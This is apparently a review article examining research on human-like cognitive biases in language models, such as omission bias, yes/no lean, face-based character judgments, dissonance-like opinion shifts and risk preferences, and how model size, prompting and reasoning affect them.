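Lee and colleagues call omission bias pervasive because every model answered "no" to both questions in some pairs. But a model that answered at random would answer "no" twice in a quarter of pairs and "yes" twice in another quarter. The difference between the two rates is better evidence of bias. By that measure, ten of the 13 models leaned towards inaction. GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 leaned slightly towards action, by amounts that chance could easily produce. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered "yes" twice in about 47 pairs and "no" twice in about 13, which looks like a reversal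 of the human bias. Within the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, the larger model answered "no" twice less often than the smaller one.

These figures may not measure omission bias alone, because "no" means inaction in both versions of every scenario. OMIT includes only the equivalent of the two questions about leaving in the roommate example, where the biases add together. A model that leaned strongly towards "no" but had no preference for inaction would still score highly, and the apparent reversal in Gemini 2.0 Flash could be a lean towards "yes". GPT-4o's low score is consistent with this explanation, since it was the only model that didn't lean towards "no" in Study 2. Adding the reworded questions to OMIT would separate the two biases, but would also double the number of prompts.

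The absolute rates also depend on the filter, which selects scenarios on which models tend to be inconsistent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" twice in 17.9% of the selected scenarios but in only 8.3% of a random sample from the full pool. OMIT had no human participants, so it cannot show whether any of these models has a stronger omission bias than people.

### Trying to remove it with prompts

Lee and colleagues also tested four changes to the prompt on eight of the models. Under the original prompt, the models answered "no" twice in an average of 30.0% of pairs and "yes" twice in an average of 6.2%.

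| Prompt | "No" twice | "Yes" twice | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30.0 | 6.2 | 63.7 |
| Think step by step first | 14.0 | 14.3 | 71.7 |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 20.7 | 11.1 | 68.2 |
| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40.4 | 5.3 | 54.3 |
| Answer, imagine the reversed default, answer again | 56.7 | 1.3 | 42.0 |

Prompting the models to think step by step almost eliminated their average lean towards inaction, but they were still inconsistent in 28% of pairs, down from 36%. Much of the omission bias had turned into action bias. When Gemma 3 12B was inconsistent, it had previously answered "no" to both questions in a pair far more often than "yes" to both. With the new prompt, it answered "yes" to both more than twice as often as "no" to both. Measuring only the omission rate would therefore overstate the prompt's success.

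The two prompts that made matters worse both asked for a tentative answer first. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model under uncertainty settles on inaction and then uses its reasoning to justify it, whereas a model that begins from a principle can apply it to both versions. The order of steps is a plausible explanation, but their evidence for the role of principles is weak. They searched the step-by-step reasoning on pairs that had originally received two "no" answers. A named ethical theory or principle appeared in 38% of the pairs that became consistent, but also in 44% of those that changed to two "yes" answers. Stating a principle first also didn't help every model. It raised the rate of double "no" answers in Llama 3.1 8B from 49% to 90%.

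### Do the biases persist in newer models?

OMIT suggests that a lean towards inaction, or towards "no", persists in some newer models from several developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GLM-4.6 and Qwen3.5. Grok 4.3 shows no clear lean. Results can also differ for well-known dilemmas. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (January 2026) used a trolley problem in which flipping a switch saves several people but kills one. It found that 39.2% of people chose inaction, while ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet both chose to flip the switch. The trolley problem is so widely discussed that it is a poor guide to how models handle unfamiliar dilemmas, but the result shows that chatbots do not always prefer inaction.

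The best recent evidence on the lean towards "no" comes from *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026), which tested ten newer Claude, GPT and Gemini models on dilemmas from the materials that Cheung and colleagues had used. Huang asked each model in one prompt whether it approved of a course of action and in another whether it opposed it, so a consistent model would answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other. Huang's score is the share of answers that endorse the action when "yes" means endorsing it, minus the share that endorse it when "no" does. It runs from −1, if a model always answers "no", to +1, if it always answers "yes".

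Claude Sonnet 4.5 without its thinking mode scored −0.91 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored −0.74, though both gave fewer usable answers than Huang had planned, and part of each score came from the order in which the prompt printed "yes" and "no". Other models showed little lean either way. GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning turned off scored +0.01, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored −0.08, which is within the range of chance. Claude Sonnet 5 leaned slightly towards "yes", scoring +0.07 and +0.12 in its two settings. A model that scores near zero can still have other biases related to the form of the answer. Luna, for example, favoured affirmative verdicts when letters replaced "yes" and "no".

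The lean towards "no" persists in some models from 2025 but has disappeared or reversed in some from 2026. Huang did not measure omission bias separately, but his result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 makes that model's OMIT score harder to interpret. A model that favours "no" so strongly could have answered "no" to both questions in 18% of OMIT's pairs without any preference for inaction.

### Is favouring inaction an error?

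By definition, an answer shows cognitive bias only if it depends on something that should not matter, and many people think the difference between doing harm and allowing it does matter. On most deontological views, the duty not to kill is stricter than the duty to save, so it can be wrong to push someone into danger but permissible not to pull them out. A driver who held this view might refuse to order the deer's death and also refuse to stop a friend from killing it. Both refusals follow from one principle about the driver's own acts, even though they lead to different outcomes. Lee and colleagues accept that their measure does not show whether action or inaction is morally better.

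This defence explains only part of the evidence. If the models were following moral rules, they should have recommended action in the dilemmas where inaction broke the rule. Dolan reports that they favoured inaction in those dilemmas as well as in the ones where action broke the rule. The everyday cases are even harder to defend, because neither leaving a meeting to help a roommate nor leaving the roommate to attend the meeting does the kind of harm that deontologists forbid. A stricter duty not to harm therefore cannot explain advice that depends on which of the two the user is already doing.

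An adviser's uncertainty is a better defence of favouring inaction. A chatbot usually gets one side of a story in a few sentences. If it wrongly advises someone to wait, they can often still act later, whereas a resignation or an accusation is hard to take back. The default can also carry information. Lee and colleagues describe a model that would let a scheduled operation go ahead but would not arrange the same operation if it were unscheduled, and they treat this as a failure to judge the medical evidence. But an operation is normally scheduled because a surgeon examined the patient and thought it worthwhile, and a sensible adviser who knew little else would give that some weight. Lee and colleagues kept superiors out of the omission versions so that models would not simply defer to authority, but their rules allow a hospital ethics committee to be the one about to act, and its decision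 is also evidence.

Uncertainty about a user's situation can justify favouring inaction, but how well it does so depends on the case. Waiting is no safer than acting when the harm it causes is just as permanent, as when a patient misses a necessary operation. OMIT's prompts also tend to state the consequences of each choice, which leaves less to learn by waiting. And uncertainty about the user's situation cannot explain the bias when the model is asked to answer as a typical participant would. The right answer is then whatever people choose, so a stronger omission bias than theirs is a mistake even if caution would be good advice.

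None of these defences applies to chatbots' tendency to answer "no". "Do you leave the meeting?" and "Do you stay in the meeting?" pose the same choice, with the same default and the same consequences. A user who gets "no" to both has received contradictory advice, and at least one of the answers is wrong under any ethical theory.

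## Where else do models exaggerate human judgments?

Chatbots show a stronger omission bias than people in moral dilemmas, and researchers have also reported exaggeration when models judge faces, revise opinions, learn from feedback and imitate coin flips. In each case, a model could score higher than people either because its average answer shifts further or because its average shifts about as far but its individual answers vary less. Several common measures do not distinguish the two.

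### Judging character from faces

People readily judge from a photograph whether a stranger is competent, although research has found little or no truth in these judgments. Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026), in *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, tested whether models make the same mistake. They used computer-generated faces that earlier researchers had altered in steps to look more or less competent to human raters. They showed GPT-4o two versions of the same face and asked it to pick the more competent person in half of the trials and the more incompetent person in the other half. The two versions were 2, 4 or 6 standard deviations (a measure of spread) apart on the features that people associate with competence.

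GPT-4o made the choice expected from human ratings in 87.83% of 600 trials. No people did exactly this task, so the researchers used people's nine-point ratings of the same faces to estimate that people would make the expected choice about 62.65% of the time.

A forced choice between two options can turn a slight preference into a unanimous one, because a model that always rates one face a little more competent will pick it every time. To check for this, Lehr and colleagues had GPT-4o rate some of the faces one at a time on the nine-point scale. The features linked to competence explained 81.01% of the variance in its ratings, compared with 3.59% in people's. Because the difference appeared without a forced choice, they concluded that the two-option format did not fully explain the exaggeration.

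The ratings answer the objection about format, but they don't show that GPT-4o's average rating moved further than people's. The share of variance explained depends on both how steeply ratings rise and how widely they scatter. If GPT-4o's ratings rose exactly as steeply as people's but scattered about a tenth as much, the two percentages above would be the same. Some difference in scatter is expected because the human ratings came from many people with different tastes, while GPT-4o's came from one model asked 50 times about each face. Lehr and colleagues leave open how much of the gap is due to "greater uniformity in responses".

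Uniformity probably doesn't fully explain the gap, because the gap widens when the faces differ more. For pairs 2 standard deviations apart, GPT-4o made the expected choice 70% of the time, compared with an estimated 60.44% for people. For pairs 6 standard deviations apart, the figures are 98% and 64%. If GPT-4o had the same average impressions as people, with noise reduced just enough to produce its 70% on the close pairs, the usual statistical model of such comparisons would predict about 76% on the widest pairs, not 98%. This assumes that people's ratings are equally noisy for all faces, which may not be true. People often rated the most extreme faces as less competent than more moderate ones, whereas GPT-4o consistently rated the extreme faces highest. People may also hide such judgments to avoid looking prejudiced, which would make the human estimate too low.

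Three newer models showed at least as strong a bias. GPT-5 made the expected choice in 94.33% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash Preview in 95.67% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 89%. The researchers also asked which person to hire as a university president, whose startup to fund and who should manage a retirement portfolio. GPT-4o recommended the more competent-looking person 75.19% of the time, and the newer models did so between 87% and 97% of the time. The researchers had no human comparison for these decisions, and they told the models to rely on their instincts when unsure, which may have made the models more likely to answer. Still, even if a model's average bias is no larger than a person's, its uniformity can do harm, because a company that screens every applicant with one model applies the same prejudice each time, while a hundred recruiters would have somewhat different prejudices.

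### Changing opinions after writing an essay

When psychologists persuade people to argue for a view they do not hold, those people often move towards it afterwards. The shift is larger when they believe they chose to make the argument, and sometimes occurs only then. According to cognitive dissonance theory, they shift to relieve the discomfort of having acted against their beliefs. *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran et al., 2025) adapted the experiment for GPT-4o. The model wrote an essay for Vladimir Putin, against him, or on an unrelated topic. The prompt then told it to ignore the essay, draw on its broad knowledge, and rate Putin on four seven-point questions.

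The main experiment used 900 conversations. In half, the prompt required a particular essay. In the other half, it said GPT-4o could choose freely, but that one kind of essay would be more useful. The table gives the average ratings, in standard deviations from the overall mean.

| Essay | Ordered to write it | Told it could choose |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.846 | +1.241 |
| Unrelated topic | −0.100 | +0.005 |
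| Against Putin | −0.913 | −1.081 |
| Gap between for and against | 1.759 | 2.322 |

Lehr and colleagues describe these effects as far larger than any found in people. They measure them with Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two group averages by the typical spread of answers within the groups. With free choice, the gap was 2.322 and the spread was 0.556:

d = 2.322 / 0.556 = 4.18

If the answers had been three times as spread out around the same two averages, d would have been 1.39, a third of its actual value, even though GPT-4o's average ratings would have changed by the same amount. Repeated answers from one model tend to be more alike than answers from different people, so a very large d does not show that the model's opinion moved further than a person's would.

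The shift in points is a better guide. According to Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?*, GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher after choosing the favourable essay than after choosing the critical one, and his impact on Russia 2 points higher. Those are big changes on a seven-point scale. Lehr told the Gazette that 600 words do not usually change people's views of a public figure that much. But the study did not ask people the same questions, so we cannot say how much larger the model's shift was.

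The effect of choice is better supported, because it comes from comparing GPT-4o with itself, and the spread of answers was nearly the same under both prompts. Offering a choice widened the gap by about a third. But three-quarters of the wider gap was already there when the prompt gave the model no choice, and dissonance theory predicts little change in people under that condition. Most of GPT-4o's shift therefore does not follow the human pattern.

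A simpler explanation is that a language model predicts each word from the text before it, so several hundred words of praise for Putin make further praise more likely. Lehr and colleagues accept that this may account for part of the shift. Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, argue that nothing resembling dissonance is needed to explain it. They repeated the first, smaller experiment in three versions, sometimes having GPT-4o write the essay and sometimes supplying it in the user's message. GPT-4o's ratings followed the essay either way, even though a model given somebody else's essay has no action of its own to reconcile with its views.

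These reruns strongly support the simpler explanation of the overall shift, but they don't explain why the choice prompt made the shift larger, because they did not vary free choice. Cummins and colleagues point out that small changes to a prompt can alter a model's output in ways that seem strange to people. The two prompts also differed in tone, since one demanded an essay and the other asked for help. Varying politeness separately from choice would help separate their effects. The larger shift doesn't seem to come from better essays, because adjusting for another model's ratings of their quality did not reduce the effect.

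In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues say that they claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, and that new data invalidate their critics' evidence. The original result also held for essays about Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi. GPT-4o seems to respond to the choice wording, but that is weak evidence for the "functional analog" of a human self that the original study proposed.

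### Learning from repeated choices

Models can also match or exceed a human bias on average while learning differently from people. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) compared 110 people with two models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each participant chose between options A and B 100 times and saw the payoffs of both after every round.

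In one task, option A always gave 0 points, while option B gave 1 point with a probability of 90% and lost 10 points otherwise, so B lost 0.1 points per round on average. Another task reversed the signs, so B usually lost 1 point but occasionally won 10, which made it slightly better than A on average. People who learn from experience tend to choose as though rare outcomes mattered less than they do, which favours B in the first task and A in the second.

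Horowitz and Plonsky ran each model in two ways. The chat version left earlier rounds in the conversation, while the summary version listed them all again in every prompt. The last column of the table shows how often choices went to the option that had paid more in the previous round, averaged over all four tasks in the study.

| Participant | Chose B, rare loss (%) | Chose B, rare gain (%) | Agreed with last-round rule (%) |
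|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71 | 28 | 67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, chat | 85 | 14 | 91 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, summary | 74 | 16 | 84 |
| GPT-4o mini, chat | 82 | 49 | 78 |
| GPT-4o mini, summary | 90 | 33 | 82 |

When the rare outcome was a loss, both models chose B more often than people did. B pays more than A in 90% of rounds, so anyone who strictly follows the last-round rule will choose B about 90% of the time. The summary version of GPT-4o mini did so, and its choices in that task agreed with the rule 98% of the time. The larger average effect therefore doesn't mean that the models gave the loss less weight. Immediately after a loss of 10 points, they avoided B more strongly than people did, but one round later they had almost entirely gone back to it.

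People's reactions lasted longer than the models' and were harder to predict. People were most willing to choose B three rounds after the rare loss, then gradually became more wary of it again. Those who had picked A and watched B lose 10 points chose B next 58% of the time, compared with 48% after watching it win. Horowitz and Plonsky link the delayed reaction to people searching for patterns in the outcomes, which were random. Neither model showed either effect.

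When the rare outcome was a gain, 92% of the choices made by the chat version of GPT-4o mini matched another rule, abandoning an option whenever it failed to yield a positive amount. Since A yielded nothing and B usually lost a point, this rule meant switching on almost every round. The model chose B 49% of the time, and a researcher who looked only at that rate could mistake the alternation for less biased judgment than people show about rare gains.

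### Inventing coin flips

Older work on coin flips shows especially clearly the difference between an effect that is larger on average and one that is more rigid. A fair coin switches between heads and tails half the time. When people invent a sequence, they switch about 60% of the time and avoid long runs. In *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023) found that models from the GPT-3.5 generation could also generate sequences that look random in this human sense. They compared the models' sequences with a mathematical model of the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely, rather than with a new human sample.

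Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, compared six models from 2023 and 2024 with published human results. Even at high temperature, a setting that makes output more varied, most models switched between heads and tails about five times in eight coin flips, or 71% of the seven possible switches. Across the models, more than 94% of sequences began with heads, compared with about 80% of people's. Both biases are in the same direction as people's but larger on average.

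Llama 3's flips were also much more predictable than people's. It began 97.4% of its sequences with heads, tails, heads, heads, an opening that a fair coin produces once in 16 attempts. That opening switches sides at two of three opportunities, which is close to the human rate, so only its constant repetition is unusual. Van Koevering and Kleinberg also measured how well the previous seven flips predicted the eighth. The average squared error is 0.25 for a fair coin and slightly above 0.24 for people, but it was only 0.149 for Llama 3. Not every model was too regular, since Llama 3.1 scored 0.248, which makes its flips harder to predict than people's.

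Copying flip sequences from existing text does not easily explain the frequent switching. The researchers searched half a million documents from Wikipedia and another half million from a large web collection and found no sequences of ten or more flips. The format of the answer mattered more. When Llama 3 wrote its flips without spaces, its switching rate fell from 64.9% to 38.2%, below the 50% expected of a fair coin, so the model went from exaggerating the human bias toward switching to reversing it.

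Word order in the prompt produced another reversal. People begin with heads 87% of the time when the instructions mention heads first, and 67% when they mention tails first. At high temperature, a small Qwen model began with heads 47.4% of the time when the prompt mentioned heads first, and 91.2% when it mentioned tails first.

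## Do stronger models and longer reasoning remove the biases?

Many of the models described so far are old, and newer ones may not share their biases. On questions with a right answer, stronger models make fewer of the usual human errors. On questions of preference, models became more like people until about 2024, but several newer ones choose whichever option has the highest average payoff. In the most direct test so far, longer reasoning did not reliably reduce bias.

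### Errors that grew with size and then vanished

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, gave trick questions to 455 people and ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4. In one, a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and respondents had to say when the cave was half full. The tempting answer is 30 days, but the right answer is 59 because the colony doubles on the last day. The researchers wrote 150 new puzzles of this kind because the models had probably seen the published ones in training.

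| Respondent | Tempting wrong answer (%) | Correct answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 55 | 38 |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 80 | 5 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 15 | 59 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 0 | 96 |

The earliest and smallest models gave the tempting wrong answer less than 5% of the time, but only because they mostly failed to understand the question. Models began to make this human error as they became able to understand the question, and stopped once they could solve it. A low rate of this error could therefore mean that a model was either very weak or very strong.

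ChatGPT usually wrote out its working, which earlier models did not, but this explains only part of the improvement. When Hagendorff and colleagues asked for the shortest possible answer with no explanation, ChatGPT-3.5 was about as accurate as before, and ChatGPT-4's accuracy fell only from 95% to 88%. Asking the older davinci-003 to use algebra cut its tempting, human-like answers from 80% to 29%. Much of the algebra was wrong, so other errors largely replaced the human one, and correct answers rose only to 28%.

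### Better beliefs, more human preferences

These puzzles all have a right answer, but many tests of bias ask what someone would choose. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of question in *Behavioral Economics of AI*. They tested twelve models released between 2022 and 2024 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Ten questions concerned beliefs, such as how far to trust a small sample, and six concerned preferences, mostly about risk. They asked each model each question 100 times and classed every response as rational, human-like (showing the usual human departure from rationality) or neither.

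The table counts the questions on which each developer's large model gave mostly one kind of answer.

| Model | Beliefs: mostly rational (of 10) | Preferences: mostly rational (of 6) | Preferences: mostly human-like (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-4 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Smaller and older models tended to give less rational answers about beliefs and less human-like answers about preferences. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave mostly rational answers to five belief questions, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro to two. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one preference question, and Claude 3 Haiku to three. Across the four developers, the newer large models gave rational answers about beliefs 41 percentage points more often than their predecessors, and human-like answers about preferences 27 points more often. Large models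 differed from small ones of the same generation in a similar way, though the increase in human-like preferences was not statistically significant.

All twelve models are now old, and six preference questions are weak evidence of a general trend. The size comparison is also partly guesswork because several sizes are unofficial estimates. Bini and colleagues treat GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4, but OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size.

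A forecasting task supports the result for beliefs, with some exceptions. Models saw a chart of 40 values generated by this rule:

x(t) = μ + ρ × x(t − 1) + random noise

Here μ is a constant, and ρ determines how much of each value carries over to the next. People forecast as though ρ were higher than it is, so they expect an unusually high or low value to persist for too long. The smaller models made the same mistake, while the large models' forecasts for the next value were close to rational. But the large models also overestimated ρ when they forecast five steps ahead. Giving them more detail about the rule made even their forecasts for the next value more biased, although it makes no difference to people's forecasts.

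Bini and colleagues also told the models to think as a rational investor who uses expected utility, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability. This raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points for preferences and 3.3 for beliefs. On three of the preference questions, adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility brought no reliable further gain. On the same questions, adding a summary of the human errors, with an instruction to avoid them, reduced rational answers by about 29 points and increased human-like ones by about 20.

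The researchers suggest that the extra information overloaded the models. Alternatively, the summary's detailed description of how people choose may have made the models more likely to choose the same way, despite the instruction not to. Testing a summary of equal length on an unrelated subject would help separate the two explanations.

### Why beliefs and preferences might part

A belief question usually has a checkable answer. If a model overestimates how much a small sample proves, a statistician can mark the answer wrong, and a developer can train the model on the correct one. Preferences are harder to correct. It is not a mistake to take a sure $500 over an even chance of $1,000, or to gamble on losing $1,000 or nothing to avoid a sure loss of $500. The choices are inconsistent only when the same person makes both and the starting sums make the final outcomes identical, as in the framing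 problem that Binz and Schulz gave to GPT-3. A rater who sees one answer at a time has no error to correct, and may well prefer the answer that most people would give.

Bini and colleagues similarly conjecture that more data and computing power help large models find statistical truths, while training on human ratings makes their preferences more like people's. They did not test either idea.

### Size and detail across 45 models

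*The Bias is in the Details* covers many more models, but counts a reversed answer as resistance to the bias. OpenAI's o4-mini had the lowest rate of biased answers, 17.8%, and Qwen2.5-0.5B, a tiny model from Alibaba, had the highest, 57.3%. The Qwen2.5 family provides the cleanest comparison of size because it includes seven versions. Size means the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

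| Qwen2.5 version (billions of parameters) | Biased answers (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57.3 |
| 1.5 | 54.4 |
| 3 | 40.5 |
| 7 | 38.9 |
| 14 | 33.7 |
| 32 | 30.6 |
| 72 | 30.6 |

Bias fell steadily up to 32 billion parameters and then stopped falling. The researchers saw a similar levelling off across their whole sample.

Their summary figure for size is less useful. They write in the abstract that models above 32 billion parameters can reduce bias in 39.5% of cases, but in the conclusion that such models can reduce it by up to 39.5%. This number is the difference between 57.3 and 17.8, so it probably compares the most biased model with the least biased one. Those two models had different developers and training, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of size.

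The researchers also wrote each prompt at five levels of detail, from a bare question to one with background facts and instructions to be objective. The average rate of biased answers fell from 39.0% at the lowest level to 34.5% at the highest. Availability bias fell most, from 27.8% to 12.9% at the fourth level. But overattribution, the habit of blaming someone's behaviour on their character instead of their circumstances, rose from 33.3% to 47.7% at the third level. The added detail may have led the models to focus on the behaviour itself.

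The researchers conclude that reasoning models had an advantage only on framing, but in their scores the benefit seems to have depended on the model. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, gave fewer biased answers than Qwen2.5-32B on all eight biases, averaging 20.0% against 30.6%. But a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1 did no better on average than the ordinary Llama 3.3 of the same size (26.2% against 26.0%).

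### What reasoning corrects and what it leaves

Some recent models let the user switch reasoning on and off, so researchers can test its effect without comparing two different models. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, first checked whether models followed four basic rules of consistent choice. One rule is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Models followed the rules more often when they reasoned first. In some of these tests, the researchers told the model to maximise its money, so part of the improvement may come from better arithmetic.

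To measure loss aversion, the researchers offered a coin toss that would win G dollars or lose L dollars, with both sums between $5 and $14. They fitted this equation to the model's decisions:

P(accept) = σ(b₀ + b₁ × G + b₂ × L)

The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The ratio λ = −b₂ / b₁ shows how many extra dollars of possible gain the model needs for each extra dollar of possible loss. A λ of 2 means that losses count twice as much as gains, and people's values are typically above 1. Qwen3 with reasoning switched on had a λ of about 1, so it weighed gains and losses equally. On this test, the human bias was absent, not reversed. (For several models that did not reason, the fitted equation implied that a larger loss made the bet more attractive. They had probably failed to understand the task, and λ means little for them.)

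Other departures from rational choice remained. The researchers offered a prize for drawing a red ball from one of two urns, one with equal numbers of red and black balls and the other with an unknown mixture. People tend to prefer the urn with the known mixture, a tendency called ambiguity aversion. Most of the models chose that urn almost every time, a much stronger preference than people usually show.

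The endowment effect was reversed in every model tested. Qwen3-4B, a small model that supplied most of the detailed results, would pay an average of $7.89 for items such as a mug or an umbrella but would sell them for $5.17. These prices are inconsistent, because a trader could profit by selling the model an item at the higher price and buying it back at the lower one.

Tak and colleagues wondered whether the model assumed that sellers wanted to get rid of their items, so they described the item as an unexpected gift that somebody else had asked to buy. The average selling price was $4.13, compared with $3.84 when the prompt said that the owner wanted to get rid of it. Both prices were still far below what the model would pay. The researchers suggest that training models to be helpful leads them to name a fair price instead of bargaining for themselves, but they did not test this.

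### Does more reasoning help?

Kraishan's experiment comes closest to testing whether bias shrinks as reasoning gets longer. He compared reasoning models with matched non-reasoning versions using the unsigned score |s|, which ignores direction and so is unaffected by the probable sign error in his results. The reasoning models were slightly more biased, scoring 0.031 higher on average (95% interval −0.010 to +0.074). The difference is not statistically significant (p = .157), so Kraishan does not claim that reasoning makes models worse. But the interval also suggests that any improvement is small, since its lower end is a reduction of only 0.010 and most of the scores he compared were between 0.24 and 0.30.

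Five of Kraishan's 30 items test loss aversion, and they weaken this conclusion because a model can get the largest possible |s| on them just by calculating average payoffs and answering decisively. If reasoning raised |s| on these items from 0.6 to 0.9 simply by making the model more decisive, the overall average would rise by 0.05, enough to hide a small improvement elsewhere. Kraishan looked for a trend within each bias and found no reliable one, though a test with only five items could easily miss one.

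He also found that models did not always use the amount of reasoning he asked for. He set limits in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes, and recorded how many each model used.

| Model | Reasoning off | Limit 1,024 | Limit 4,096 | Limit 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,188 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
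| Qwen3 | 1,074 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

Claude stayed within its reasoning limits but never came close to the larger ones. The service Kraishan used converted GPT-5.1's limit into a general effort level, and all three settings produced almost the same amount of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoned even when he asked them not to, and often exceeded the lowest limit. A study that recorded only the requested limits would have reported four levels of reasoning, but GPT-5.1 had only two in practice.

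When Kraishan measured reasoning by the tokens actually spent, he found no reliable fall in |s| for any model. The signed scores of Claude and GPT-5.1 became slightly more negative as reasoning increased (p = .018 and p = .010), which he interprets as a drift further from the human direction. If his signs are reversed, these models may instead have become slightly more human-like on most of the biases. Either way, the fitted change is small, about 0.05 for Claude and 0.07 for GPT-5.1 between no reasoning and the most they typically used. These results are weak evidence about very long reasoning, because even the highest averages for a single test item were only about 3,400 tokens.

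An instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering may have helped slightly more. When Kraishan added it to the five anchoring items, anchoring fell on all of them, by an average of 0.015 from a starting score of 0.163. In the marketing manager example, that equals 1.5 percentage points of the budget. The result narrowly misses significance (p = .057). With only five items, a simple test of direction could not have reached the usual 5% level, because five changes in the same direction occur by chance 6.25% of the time. The instruction is easy to add and deserves a larger test, but it leaves about nine-tenths of the anchoring in place.

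### More human, or less?

Bini and colleagues found preferences becoming more human-like, whereas Kraishan reports that newer models move against the human direction. Both trends can appear in one series of models. In *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, a version of a gambling task that 747 people had completed. GPT-4.1 gambled about as often as people did, while the older models gambled less. But its estimated loss aversion had fallen well below people's, and below the neutral point at which losses and gains count equally. If Wang and colleagues had only counted gambles, they would have seen the models becoming more human-like and missed this drop in loss aversion.

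The newest evidence suggests that many models have since moved towards plain calculation. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 game tokens and a sure amount between 5 and 15. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, so a model that starts accepting the sure amount well below 10 is risk-averse. The switching point was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which the researchers count as risk-neutral. The sure amounts were whole numbers, so a model that rejects 9 and accepts 10 has a switching point of about 9.5. The researchers ran these models without their built-in reasoning modes, so the change does not depend on longer reasoning.

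Claude Opus 5 was an exception. It was more risk-averse, and its switching point moved by 1.46 tokens depending on whether the researchers presented the sure amounts together or separately. The same change had no effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. Claude Opus 5.5 was even more cautious and often refused to choose. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that making models larger does not inevitably make them risk-neutral.

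Timing could explain some of the conflict. The models that Bini and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier, and models' preferences may have become more human-like until then, before the trend changed. Differences in scoring probably explain more of it. A model that always maximises the average payoff is risk-neutral in the test by Mikaelson and colleagues and has no loss aversion in the one by Tak and colleagues, but it can look strongly reversed on Kraishan's loss aversion items. His other reversals may come from the sign error, in which case the findings conflict less.

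Average payoffs also leave some choices undecided. In both the disease problem and the framing problem with $1,000 and $2,000, the sure option and the gamble are worth the same on average. In the urn problem, nothing suggests that the unknown mixture is better or worse. Many models follow the human pattern on such ties, sometimes to excess. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the usual human pair of answers to the money problem all 100 times. On disease-type problems, even the smallest framing gap among the six models in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* was 27 percentage points, compared with 19 points among students who had read little or no extra information. (The students always saw the gain scenarios first, so the comparison is rough.)

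Newer models may therefore choose by average payoff when one option is clearly better on average, and show human-like habits when neither is. Reasoning models seem less prone to these habits, since Ge and colleagues found no framing effect in the models' risky choices. Researchers could test this idea by changing the odds in a framing problem so that the gamble is sometimes clearly better than the sure option and sometimes clearly worse. If the idea is right, the wording should matter most when the two options have equal average payoffs.

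## How far does imitation of human text explain the pattern?

Imitation of human text is an obvious possible source of the human habits that remain in newer models. The imitation hypothesis is that a model trained to predict human text reproduces human judgments, including errors, which is why researchers originally expected human-like biases. The hypothesis is harder to reconcile with biases that are missing, exaggerated or reversed, unless something makes a model's answers differ from what it learned from that text.

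### What faithful copying predicts

If 60% of people choose the certain option in one version of a framing problem and 45% choose it in the other, a model that copied these proportions faithfully would choose it in 60% of its responses to the first version and 45% of its responses to the second. Its bias would have the same direction and size as the human bias. Faithful copying therefore cannot produce a reversal such as the one Kraishan reports for framing, if his signs are right.

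However, people often write about decisions after they have had time to think, and editors correct some of what they write. A model could therefore imitate its training text perfectly and still answer differently from students in a laboratory. This makes the imitation hypothesis hard to refute, because its defenders can blame any mismatch on the text. Researchers can test it more easily when they know what text a model was trained on, or can change that text.

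### Picking the likeliest answer

Models often don't answer in the proportions they have learned. Users can set a temperature, T, which controls how varied the answers are. If p is the probability that a model has learned for a one-word answer, the probability that it gives that answer is:

q = p^(1/T) / (the sum of p^(1/T) over all possible answers)

At T = 1, q equals p. As T approaches zero, the model gives its most likely answer almost every time. This table uses hypothetical figures to show how a copied framing effect changes as the temperature falls.

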